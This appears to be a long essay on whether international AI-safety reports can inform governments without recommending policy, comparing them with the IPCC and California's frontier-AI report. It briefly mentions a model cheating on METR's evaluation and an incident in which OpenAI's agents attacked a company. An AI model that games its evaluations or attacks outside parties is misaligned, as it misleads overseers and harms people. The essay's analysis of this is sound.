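The section on loss of control has a subtler problem. Among the evidence gaps, it lists the difficulty of knowing when a model is likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". Better tests could show that the chance is one in a thousand, but governments would still have to decide whether that is too high, just as they had to decide what counted as dangerous warming.

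Reviews of how well safeguards work are the most useful way to inform policymakers without recommending measures, because they bear directly on decisions. In one study, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%. A minister considering compulsory labels learns from this that they help, but that most people would still be fooled. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

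The report also describes what companies and governments already do. One table compares the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, which set out how each company will handle dangerous capabilities. At the highest level of risk, Meta plans to stop developing a model, OpenAI plans to stop until its safeguards are good enough, and Microsoft plans further review and safeguards. An official can see from this that some companies have already put plans to pause in writing. Bengio and colleagues add that these frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. This is a factual observation, but it also gives a regulator an idea of what to ask for.

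Sometimes the writers report other people's recommendations instead of making their own. For example, they write that researchers have argued outside audits and common standards could strengthen risk management, because voluntary self-governance has problems. This is legitimate if they also give the opposing arguments, but in that passage they give none.

### Two lapses

The section on cyberattacks ends by clearly describing a dilemma. Attackers can find software flaws with the same methods defenders use, so broad restrictions could weaken defence. Bengio and colleagues then write that "policymakers must therefore strike a careful balance", and name three things to do: encourage rapid response, support open research where it helps defenders, and limit the uncontrolled spread of offensive capabilities.

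None of the three is specific, so the sentence may comply with the rule on the opening pages, but it breaks the one in the conclusion. The main problem is the word "therefore", which makes the advice look like a result of the evidence. A government could accept everything in the section and still decide that offensive tools are dangerous enough to justify slowing defensive research, while another could decide to restrict nothing. The section could have ended with the finding that broad restrictions would hinder both sides, and added that nobody knows which side would lose more.

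The second lapse is in the section on loss of control. In the summary box, managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation", but by the end of the section, policymakers who work on it "must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". The later wording sounds like an instruction rather than a description of what managing the risk might take. Yet the same section mentions experts who consider such scenarios implausible, and a minister who agrees with them might reasonably choose to fund other work.

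"Must" could be describing the task, since anyone who plans for this risk has to do so under uncertainty. But if a sentence can be read as either a description or an order, an editor should change it. A neutral version, which a government could use whichever policy it favours, would be "Some preparations take years, so they would have to begin before anyone knows how serious the risk is."

### One finding in four wordings

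Open-weight models show how a description turns into a recommendation. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent this kind of tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It may also weaken useful abilities. As a description, the finding could read:

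Filtering harmful material out of the training data has protected open-weight models from tampering about ten times as effectively as defences added later. Filtering may also weaken useful abilities.

Even this version contains judgements. Somebody has to decide which material is harmful, and a paper on viruses may help a vaccine laboratory as well as an attacker. The writer also chose to start with tampering, while someone who cared more about access might have started with the people who adapt open-weight models to minority languages. Bengio's team does not give a unit for "ten times as effectively" in that passage, and the phrase needs one, such as the amount of retraining needed to restore a dangerous ability.

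A conditional version puts the aim into the sentence:

> If the aim is to make open-weight models hard to retrain for harmful purposes, filtering the training data does more than adding safeguards afterwards.

The conditional introduces a new judgement, the choice of aim. Because the aim is visible, a minister with a different one can see that the sentence does not apply to them. A government that mainly wants its universities to have cheap access to powerful models would need another conditional, perhaps with a different answer. An international report could include both conditionals.

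The third version compares options and their costs:

| Option | Effect on misuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards after training, then publish the weights | Hinders casual users, but skilled ones can remove the safeguards | The developer can't withdraw the model if the safeguards fail |
| Filter the training data, then publish the weights | Makes it harder to retrain the model for harm | May weaken useful abilities, and filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone |
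| Release the weights to gradually larger groups | Testers may find dangers before everyone has the model | Delays access, and the final step is still irreversible |
| Keep the weights private and offer the model online | The developer can monitor use and correct faults for everyone | Outsiders can't freely study or adapt the model, or run it on their own computers to protect sensitive data |

In this table, the writer decides which options to include and whose costs to count. All four rows concern what a developer does with a model. A government might get more protection from biological attacks by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the table does not include that option.

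The IPCC faced the same difficulty. In its fifth assessment, many scenarios for limiting warming relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground, which was a largely unproven technology. Governments later included it in national plans as a serious option. Mahony writes that supporters of this kind of work want experts to be "map-makers" who show governments the possible routes, while critics reply that the IPCC has narrowed the range of routes.

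The comparison also needs a baseline. Bengio and colleagues describe one approach, which is to measure "marginal risk", the risk a new release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5%, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise it by about 63%. A writer who gives only the marginal figure makes publication look safer than a writer who also gives the total.

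The last version is a recommendation:

> Governments should require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data before they publish the weights of highly capable models.

To recommend a legal duty, the writer has to decide how much useful ability is worth giving up for how much protection, whether one study is enough to justify the duty, and whether the state should compel developers at all. Two people could agree on the factor of ten and still disagree on these questions, and therefore about the law.

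A report under this rule would do best to use the second and third versions. A bare description often leaves a busy official wondering why it matters, while a conditional statement explains why and lets the government choose its aim.

### Signs of a hidden recommendation

In discussing open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues write that "to avoid catastrophic harm", developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". Almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophic harm, so the sentence is in effect an unconditional recommendation. It is addressed to developers, so it is not strictly a policy recommendation, but a minister could easily take it as support for compulsory testing. A neutral version would state that developers can withhold a model's weights if they find a danger before release, but not if they find it afterwards.

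An editor can look for these signs:

- **A duty without an aim.** "Must", "should", "requires" and "there is a need for" are worth searching for. The United Nations report's summary contains the claim that realising AI's opportunities safely "requires dedicated investments and policies". Not every "must" is advice, since an attacker "must" obtain a password before using it.
- **An aim that nobody could reject.** "To avoid catastrophe" and "to ensure responsible development" can justify almost any measure.
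- **A word that has already decided the matter.** The same summary refers to "rapid, unchecked deployment" of AI. "Unchecked" implies that somebody should be checking it. "Rapid deployment, with no testing required by law" would be a fact that readers can verify, if it is true of the country in question.
- **Costs on one side only.** If a section lists the dangers of publishing weights and omits what researchers would lose without them, it recommends closed models without a single "should".
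- **A "therefore" between a fact and an action.** Something is usually missing in between, and it is usually a value.

A final check is to imagine an official who accepts all the evidence but wants the opposite policy. If that official would have to dispute the sentence, it contains more than evidence. The check won't catch a biased selection of facts, because every sentence in a one-sided section may be true. For that, the editor needs reviewers who actually want different policies. (Whether even they could make a report fully neutral is another matter.)

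### A report that does recommend

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came from a different kind of commission. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. That month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop an effective approach to AI, including "suitable guardrails". The final version came out on 17 June 2025, after outside experts, including Bengio, had reviewed a draft.

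Bommasani and colleagues say they do not argue for or against any particular law, but they favour certain kinds of measure, which they set out in eight principles. They want the state to make developers more transparent, starting by requiring them to publish information about their systems. They also support protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm that occurs after release. They call this approach "trust but verify".

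Only three of the eight principles contain the word "should". One of the other five describes whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and public information-sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". It is worded as a description but works as a recommendation, because the preceding principle makes greater transparency the goal. In Pielke's terms, the writers are open advocates for a type of policy, though they leave the choice between bills to the legislature.

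The difference from the international report is clearest where both cover incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers and policymakers have discussed more systematic reporting as one possible way to set priorities among risks, which doesn't give a legislator enough to start drafting. Bommasani and colleagues provide enough by explaining what a reporting system would be for. They argue that even perfectly designed safety rules can't prevent every harm, so a state needs to learn what goes wrong in practice. Existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with some of these harms, and a review of those powers would show where new ones are needed.

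The California group could also use a wider range of evidence because it was free to recommend measures. It drew lessons from the early internet, consumer products and energy policy, arguing that the science of AI is too immature to rely on experiments alone. Such lessons are hard to present without implying what policymakers should do, so they suit a report that can make recommendations.

In return, the writers gave up some of their claim to be a neutral source. A legislator who thinks disclosure rules burden small companies can dismiss the whole report, including its factual parts, as the case for the other side. The writers also left out effects on employment, the environmental impact of data centres and many forms of misuse, and they did not make some of the hardest decisions. For example, the principle on thresholds, which determine the companies a rule applies to, mentions computing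 power and number of users as possible measures but gives no figure.

The California group could recommend measures because it was writing for one state, whose governor had asked for guardrails and whose legislature could pass them (it adopted a transparency law within months). The international writers have no single government to write for, and a call for compulsory disclosure would have given some of the governments that nominated their advisers a reason to withdraw. Whether a report recommends measures seems to depend more on who commissioned it than on its writers' convictions, since Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers in California, also belonged to the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

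## Judging whether a report can inform without recommending

A report's findings may depend on somebody's values even if the report never says what anyone should do. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, and climate scientists have had to deal with it in practice. If they do, a report presented as only informing still settles some choices that belong to the minister.

### The cost of being wrong

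The older arguments that science involves values were easy to dismiss. For example, someone has to decide whether to study AI's risks or its benefits, but that decision comes before the research and does not make the results false. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and held that justification should rest on reason and evidence alone.

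Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter at that stage too. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he argued that we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

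The same reasoning applies to an AI threat. Suppose the evidence gives a 10% chance that a new open-weight model would seriously help novices make a dangerous virus. Two governments are considering whether to restrict it. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of restricting a harmless model (a false alarm) and M the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted (a missed danger). Restricting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

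p > F / (F + M)

Government B has a large biotechnology industry that would lose more from a needless restriction. The sums are invented.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | £100 million | £1 billion |
| Cost of a missed danger | £4 billion | £4 billion |
| Probability above which restricting is cheaper | 2.4% | 20% |
| Expected cost of restricting, at 10% | £90 million | £900 million |
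| Expected cost of not restricting, at 10% | £400 million | £400 million |

Government A will restrict the model and Government B will not, although they agree completely about the evidence. If a report leaves out the 10% and states that the model helps novices make viruses, it treats a 10% chance as enough to assert the claim, which suits A but misleads B. If it states that the model gives no such help, it misleads A.

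Statistical conventions involve a similar judgement. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. But the laboratory trial for Active Site was so small that it would probably have missed a real doubling of the odds of success. Taking "no significant effect" in such a trial as reassurance means acting as if a false alarm about biological weapons were much worse than a missed danger, and few ministers would agree with that if asked directly.

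If missing a danger would mean a catastrophe costing £10 trillion, B's threshold falls from 20% to 0.01%, and almost any suspicion justifies a restriction. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) discusses how climate economists, who face the same problem, ought to represent an uncertain possibility of catastrophe. Some of them, especially Martin Weitzman, think this possibility should structure the whole analysis. In an AI report, the decision to include a very unlikely catastrophe can matter more than any number in the report.

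### Reporting the probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and the scientist who tests it cannot know every use of the result. This argument suits an international report particularly well, because its writers serve dozens of governments. If they print the 10%, A and B can each apply their own threshold.

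Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has made the same kind of judgement again. Even if he is right, this second judgement matters much less, because neither government in the example would change its decision if the true figure were 8% or 15%.

A better objection concerns the form in which advisors have to communicate their results to policymakers. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for policy advisors, partly on this ground. On the IPCC's scale, for example, an author who thinks a probability lies between 60% and 70% has to choose between "about as likely as not", which ends at 66%, and "likely", which begins there. The evidence doesn't determine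 which term to choose, so the author will probably consider which mistake would be worse.

For many AI risks, there is also no credible estimate to report. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, Jeffrey's solution works for forecasts of electricity use, but not for the risks that governments disagree about most.

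### Earlier choices and careful hedges

Jeffrey's solution also assumes that the evidence is free of values. Heather Douglas argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists face the same kind of decision much earlier, when they choose methods and decide how to classify what they observe. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model's time horizon depends heavily on whether cheating counts as success. An evaluator who worries most about overlooking a dangerous ability has reason to count it, while one who wants to know how useful the model is to an honest employer has reason not to. Giving all the figures, as METR did, is the best solution, but researchers make hundreds of smaller decisions of this sort, such as whether a doubtful answer counts as "harmful", and no report could list them all.

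Gregor Betz defended the ideal of value-free science in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge a statement until it is practically certain, so that nobody has to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. Bengio and colleagues could have done this in the executive summary of the 2026 report, where they write of loss of control that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They accept a hypothesis outright, in Rudner's sense, and do not state how sure they had to be before they wrote it. A hedged version that hardly anyone could dispute would be "No test published before December 2025 has shown a system with all the abilities that loss of control would require."

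A minister might still ask whether the risk is real, and the hedged sentence does not answer that. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, uses the phrase "no passing the buck" for the principle that scientists sometimes owe others their scientific judgement. Hedging can be a way of withholding that judgement. A report could print the hedged finding first and then the writers' own judgement, labelled as such.

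Betz's strategy works for individual sentences, but it can't make a whole report free of values. Even if every statement is certain, writers still choose which ones to include. Complete neutrality therefore seems out of reach, but some reports can still be less biased than others. Rudner himself thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgements they were making. A report can do that and still leave the choice of policy to governments.

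### The climate panel's experience

The IPCC has described its work as both neutral and non-prescriptive, and critics have focused on the claim to neutrality. In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC*, Brown (2017) and Joyce Havstad call that claim extremely misleading. They think misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC, and they advise other bodies to be careful how they describe their own aims.

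Mahony, who draws on their paper, explains that the IPCC leaves open what a government might do but treats it as settled that "something needs to be done". It is neutral between a carbon tax and a subsidy for wind power, but not between either of these and doing nothing. Few governments object to this because most have agreed to limit warming, but they have no comparable agreement on AI.

Avoiding choices also has drawbacks. The IPCC's working group on cutting emissions collects computer scenarios of the future from research teams around the world and accepts any that meet minimal standards, so it doesn't have to decide whose vision of the future deserves attention. But Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, finds that the collection covers too few possible futures and includes too little about effects on particular countries. It serves some users better than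 others, so the method is not neutral in its results. The alphabetical tables in the 2026 AI report likewise help officials most if they already know which practices matter.

A member of the IPCC's own leadership proposed an alternative. Ottmar Edenhofer was a co-chair of that working group, and in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* he describes scientists as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. He set out the theory with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, begin with three existing models of expert advice:

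- **Technocratic:** researchers choose both the goal and the means. For example, economists might calculate that warming should stay below 1.5°C and also propose how to achieve it.
- **Decisionist:** politicians choose the goal, such as 2°C, and researchers find the best means.
- **Pragmatic:** researchers, politicians and the public discuss goals and means together.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject the decisionist model, which seems the obvious way to inform without recommending, because means have side effects that can change people's minds about the goal. A government might adopt a strict temperature target, learn that meeting it would require growing crops for fuel on a vast area of farmland, and reasonably decide that it wants a different target. Researchers who treated the target as fixed would never ask whether it should change.

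Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessments in which researchers and the people concerned explore several routes to several goals, with the side effects and trade-offs of each. Governments can then revise their goals as well as choose their means. They propose this because they consider the pragmatic model sound in principle but too vague about what researchers should contribute. An assessment of open-weight models done this way would describe how to prevent misuse, how each measure affects universities, small companies and countries that cannot build their own models, and which of these concerns would lead a government to prefer that measure.

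Rudner's argument still partly applies to the proposal. According to *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a thesis at Radboud University, the proposal is meant to avoid the argument's implications by leaving the final responsibility for policy choices to politicians. But someone still has to decide what goes on the map, as with any table of options. Mapping is better than claiming to have no values, because it makes the values easier to see.

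### Does the 2026 report lean towards action?

Bengio and colleagues promise not to recommend specific policies or endorse any particular regulatory approach, but they do not promise neutrality. So the test is whether a government that prefers to do little could use their report as comfortably as one that prefers to do a lot.

The report has eight sections on risks and no comparable sections on benefits. Bengio and colleagues state this focus and mention benefits in healthcare, research and education. In terms of the earlier formula, however, they provide much more evidence on the harm from a missed danger than on the harm from a false alarm. A reader who counts the harm from a false alarm as zero will have a threshold of zero, and any risk at all will seem to justify a restriction. The defence is that governments asked for a report on risks and can learn about the benefits from their economics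 ministries or from companies, which readily promote them. That is reasonable if ministers combine the two. Bengio and colleagues also discuss some drawbacks of control, for instance that international coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves countries less room to experiment with regulation.

The evidence dilemma is a more delicate case. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe the danger of waiting in stronger terms than the danger of acting too early. Acting too early can entrench "ineffective interventions", while waiting can lead to "potentially serious negative impacts". Elsewhere they add that early measures could also be harmful. But at the start of the chapter on risk management, they mention only the danger of waiting. They write that policymakers face hard choices before they have clarity, "but waiting for more evidence could leave society vulnerable".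 The UN panel uses this one-sided version too. It probably results from shortening a longer sentence, but it still leans towards action.

The third case is the claim that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust. The claim is sound as a comparison. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1%. Independence matters because a trick that beats one filter often helps against the next. If an attack that gets past the first safeguard has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, 2.5% of attacks succeed, which is 25 times as many. Bengio and colleagues mention independence in the chapter on risk management but not in the summary.

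The claim is not a recommendation, since a minister can accept it and still decide that one safeguard is enough. But it omits the drawbacks of each extra layer, such as delays and refusals of honest requests, and the word "robust" implies approval. The wording therefore slightly favors more safeguards, though this is much less serious than telling policymakers what they "must" do.

In the report, Bengio and colleagues ask what level of risk is acceptable, which is the central question of values, and commendably leave it unanswered. They note that acceptable thresholds may differ between regions, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A government that wanted to leave such decisions to companies could accept all of these statements.

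### What the UN panel calls good governance

The United Nations report contains much stronger statements. The panel calls AI agents "a step change that demands action" and says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer chatbots. It also wants governance to address the economic and technical systems that make disinformation profitable, not only individual posts. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the launch, Maria Ressa called this shift from moderating content to regulating systems the report's "strongest directional claim". Such claims may be right, but a report that makes them does more than describe the evidence.

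The panel's statements about governance vary in how prescriptive they are. Its claim that realising AI's benefits while limiting its risks "requires good governance" is almost empty, because a government could call any policy good governance, including light regulation. The panel also warns that without certain investments AI may fail to create "good jobs", which it defines as jobs with fair pay, autonomy for workers and a path to social dignity. This definition is clearly a value judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

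The panel's description of a "balanced approach" comes closer to a recommendation. It says such an approach would combine binding laws with voluntary codes and standards, which makes relying on voluntary codes alone unbalanced by definition. The panel also states that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. But it lists the effectiveness of these instruments among its evidence gaps and calls the evidence "thin". No one can know that the instruments are the necessary ones without knowing how well they work.

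The panel also has a possible conflict of interest. It describes the existing forums for discussion between companies, governments and scientists as partial and ad hoc, then names a platform based at the UN, which created the panel, as "one promising option". The platform may well be promising, but the panel does not set out the drawbacks.

The panel comes close to Edenhofer and Kowarsch's method in its passage on children and chatbots. It begins with the options under discussion, such as age checks and limits on risky features. It then points out that banning minors from generative AI would cut them off from useful applications in education and health, and would not protect adults. The lack of protection for adults should make a government reconsider its goal, since it may want to protect all vulnerable users, not only young ones. The panel could have stopped there or compared legal incentives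 with the other options, but it declares that such incentives are needed.

### How much evidence a policy needs

Both reports describe the evidence dilemma, but neither can solve it, because the solution depends on how a government weighs the two errors. Several researchers have proposed what a government should do in the meantime, and four of them contributed to the 2026 report. Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor were in its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

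In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can bias policy, because some harms are easier to measure than others and companies control much of the evidence about their own products. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and report what they do.

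In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* the same year, Bommasani and a larger group that included Narayanan put more emphasis on evidence as a guide. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, increasing disclosure of safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and legally protecting outside researchers.

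Narayanan and Kapoor are the most sceptical of drastic early measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect people to have time to adapt, and they worry that attempts to keep powerful models from most people would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather make society more resilient to harm from any source, and they also support policies that reduce uncertainty.

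The earlier example helps explain why people who disagree about AI agree about gathering evidence. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the open-weight model is dangerous. The test would save Government A, which would otherwise restrict the model, an expected loss of £90 million. It would save Government B, which would otherwise leave the model alone, an expected loss of £400 million. Both would pay £20 million for the test, although they disagree about the restriction. Real tests are worth less because they are imperfect and take time, and the harm may occur before they are finished.

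Researchers still disagree about what the default should be until the evidence arrives. Casper and his co-authors think that a risk may look small only because nobody has been able to examine it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that advocates of strong measures underestimate the harm a false alarm can do. The Hugging Face incident partly supports both views. OpenAI's agents did things that few people had thought likely so soon, and OpenAI missed the early signs, but the company the agents attacked detected them and limited the damage.

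Gathering evidence first is itself a policy, because disclosure rules cost companies money and a government may decide that a small firm should not have to pay. So a report that is barred from making recommendations can't adopt the common ground as its conclusion, but it could describe the disagreement. In the introduction to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues mention only that contributors "differ on some points". A page on how these contributors weigh the two errors, and why, would have helped ministers more than another statement that both errors are possible.

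### When the chair campaigns

UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres telling governments "do not wait" as he introduced the UN panel's report on 1 July 2026. He was taking one side of the evidence dilemma on the same day that the panel presented it as a dilemma. He then left the room, saying he did so out of respect for the panel's independence. Guterres is a politician and did not write the report, so he was entitled to draw his own conclusion from it, but many people will have heard his message without reading any of the report.

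The co-chairs were more careful, though not always. Ressa told journalists that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it, a fair summary of the dilemma. When she suggested taking the matter to citizens if governments failed to act, she said she was speaking "not as a panel chair". But she also described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on", which claims more agreement than the panel's disclaimer, under which no member is expected to endorse every point. UN News also reports that she called the risks already "too high", a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

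Yoshua Bengio went much further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, calling for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release. He told the Council that "we must act now". The text is dated 23 September, two days after the panel's press release on loss of control. Bengio cited aviation and nuclear power as precedents for licensing, whereas the panel's brief had presented their safety practices as options. The published text does not make clear whether he was speaking as co-chair, as chair of the other report or for himself.

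The case against such advocacy is partly about appearances. In *To Assess or to Advocate*, Pielke asks readers to imagine a statistical agency that promoted the president's policies with every unemployment report. People who disliked the policies would start to doubt even correct numbers. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad describe a necessary trade-off between authority and autonomy in a public institution like science. On that view, someone who asks governments to treat a report as authoritative has to accept some limits on using it to promote a cause.

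The effect on trust may be smaller than critics fear. In an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues published in 2017, Americans read statements by a fictional climate scientist. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he urged action on climate change in general or limits on emissions from power stations. This is mildly reassuring for Bengio, but the experiment tested members of the public rather than ministries, and some governments may lose trust in a report that calls for licensing, as those readers did in the scientist who called for nuclear power.

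Bengio's advocacy could affect the 2026 report's content as well as how impartial it looks. He has ultimate responsibility for the report, so he has a say in how its findings describe dangers that he wants governments to address. Even an honest advocate can find the evidence for his own side more convincing.

At the launch in July, Bengio argued that the panel's work would become politicised if it made recommendations. He said that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that truth suffers when people mix them. The panel therefore supplies the evidence, the Global Dialogue discusses what countries want, and scientists remain free to take part in politics elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. When a French journalist objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science without success, Bengio answered that scientists' voices matter in policy debates, but that this panel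 is the wrong place for them.

The chair can separate his personal views from his role in practice. When Transformer interviewed him in February, the article marked which remarks he made as a researcher and not as chair, including his view that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. Few leading AI experts are likely to have no opinion on what governments should do, and readers can allow for a known opinion more easily than for a hidden one. There is some evidence of this separation in the 2026 report, since its judgement that systems could not yet cause a loss of control is inconvenient for a campaigner.

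The defence is strongest when the chair does not have the final say on the text. A chair who campaigns for licensing could let a colleague with different views decide the final wording on loss of control, and could begin every speech by saying whether he is speaking as chair or for himself.

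## Finding out whether policymakers use the reports

UN News (2026) reports that Guterres said "we can no longer say we did not know" when the UN panel's report came out. But a ministry can receive a report without reading it, and a minister can read it and still do what they had already planned, so it takes some investigation to tell whether a finding changed a decision.

### Four tests of influence

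Shared vocabulary is the weakest evidence that policymakers used a report. If a law distinguishes misuse from malfunction, its drafters may have read the International AI Safety Report, but they may instead have read the 2019 article its headings are based on, or used ordinary English words.

A citation in an official document is better evidence of use, because it shows that somebody knew of the report. But it may be a courtesy, and officials sometimes look for a source after deciding what to say. A missing citation doesn't prove much either, since a civil servant can brief a minister from a report without naming it.

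The third test is whether a decision came after a finding, but this can easily mislead. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Spain's digital minister praised the UN panel's work, then mentioned that the EU had just extended its AI law to prohibit sexual deepfakes. The panel's report covers such deepfakes, but it was only five days old, so the EU must have decided before it was published.

The strongest evidence that policymakers used a report is testimony or a record showing that one of its findings changed a decision, such as two drafts of a bill and the sponsor's explanation of why they differ. Even then, the sponsor may be crediting a respected report for a change they already wanted.

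### Paris and Delhi

The first full report came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025, where 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final statement, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The statement does not mention the report, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources named it in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, so at least some Australian officials knew of it.

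According to a summary published by AI for Good, a platform of the UN's telecommunications agency, the report was "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules", and a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read").

Whether a government signed the Paris statement is a poor guide to whether it uses the report's evidence. Britain had commissioned the report but refused to sign the statement, partly because it thought the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance.

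The Delhi declaration of February 2026, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention the International AI Safety Report or use the word "risk", although the report's team had presented the report as material for that summit. The nearest passage refers to "potential security aspects" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

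The United States is among the 90 countries listed as endorsing the text, although Common Dreams (2026) had expected the country to stay out. A text that so many governments can accept will probably leave out whatever they disagree about, so an omission from it is weak evidence about what any one ministry had read.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN panel had a better opportunity in July 2026, because governments had created the Global Dialogue partly to discuss its findings. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 60 ministers. The panel ended its presentation with "Please act".

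The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first morning, contains 29 government statements. Five mention the panel's report or work: those of Luxembourg, Lesotho, Algeria, Spain, and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 developing countries and China. None of the 29 announces a decision based on the report. This is unsurprising because most speakers had a three-minute limit and spent the time on their own programmes.

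Luxembourg's prime minister expected the report to help leaders "make the right choices". Uruguay's representative said it confirmed many concerns developing countries had raised throughout the process. This is a use of the report, because a negotiator is harder to dismiss when a scientific panel supports her concerns, but the report had not changed her group's position.

Policymakers may also cite a report without reading it closely. The president of the General Assembly referred to the panel's "final report" in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, although the report has "preliminary" in its title.

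The co-chairs of the Dialogue later summarised what governments had agreed on. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence, none of which mentions the panel's report by name. The first says that countries need capacity as well as access to AI, which the panel had also found. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments had already ranked capacity-building first in consultations before the meeting, while most other groups ranked safety first.

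Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion that Brookings published in August. Participants thought the panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to cover safety and security. If they are right, the report affected what governments discuss, which matters but is hard to trace to a decision.

### The EU code

All four risks that the EU's code of practice specifies have counterparts in the International AI Safety Report. But the code takes its central term, "systemic risk", from the AI Act, so the drafters did not copy the report's vocabulary.

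The timing fits only loosely. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, about six months after the first full report. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter say the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. They therefore began before the full report existed, although the interim version had been out since May 2024. Bengio also chaired one of the drafting groups. The two texts may agree because some of the same people worked on both, and either text could have influenced the other.

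### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is the best-documented case, and it allows a comparison between two reports. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2025, after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and it was then largely about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Newsom's working group published its final report on 17 June, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. By 8 July the bill also required large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents.

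| Test | California report | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Transparency as the main way to ensure safety | "Evidence dilemma" in a committee analysis, "malfunctions, misuse" in the July bill |
| Citation | Two committee analyses say the bill seeks to implement it | The July analysis quotes it on the evidence dilemma |
| Timing | The bill expanded within three weeks of publication | The bill introduced the month after publication was still mainly about whistleblowers |
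| Testimony | Wiener said he had incorporated parts of it | Anonymous participants in the Brookings discussion said the incident-reporting rules drew on it |

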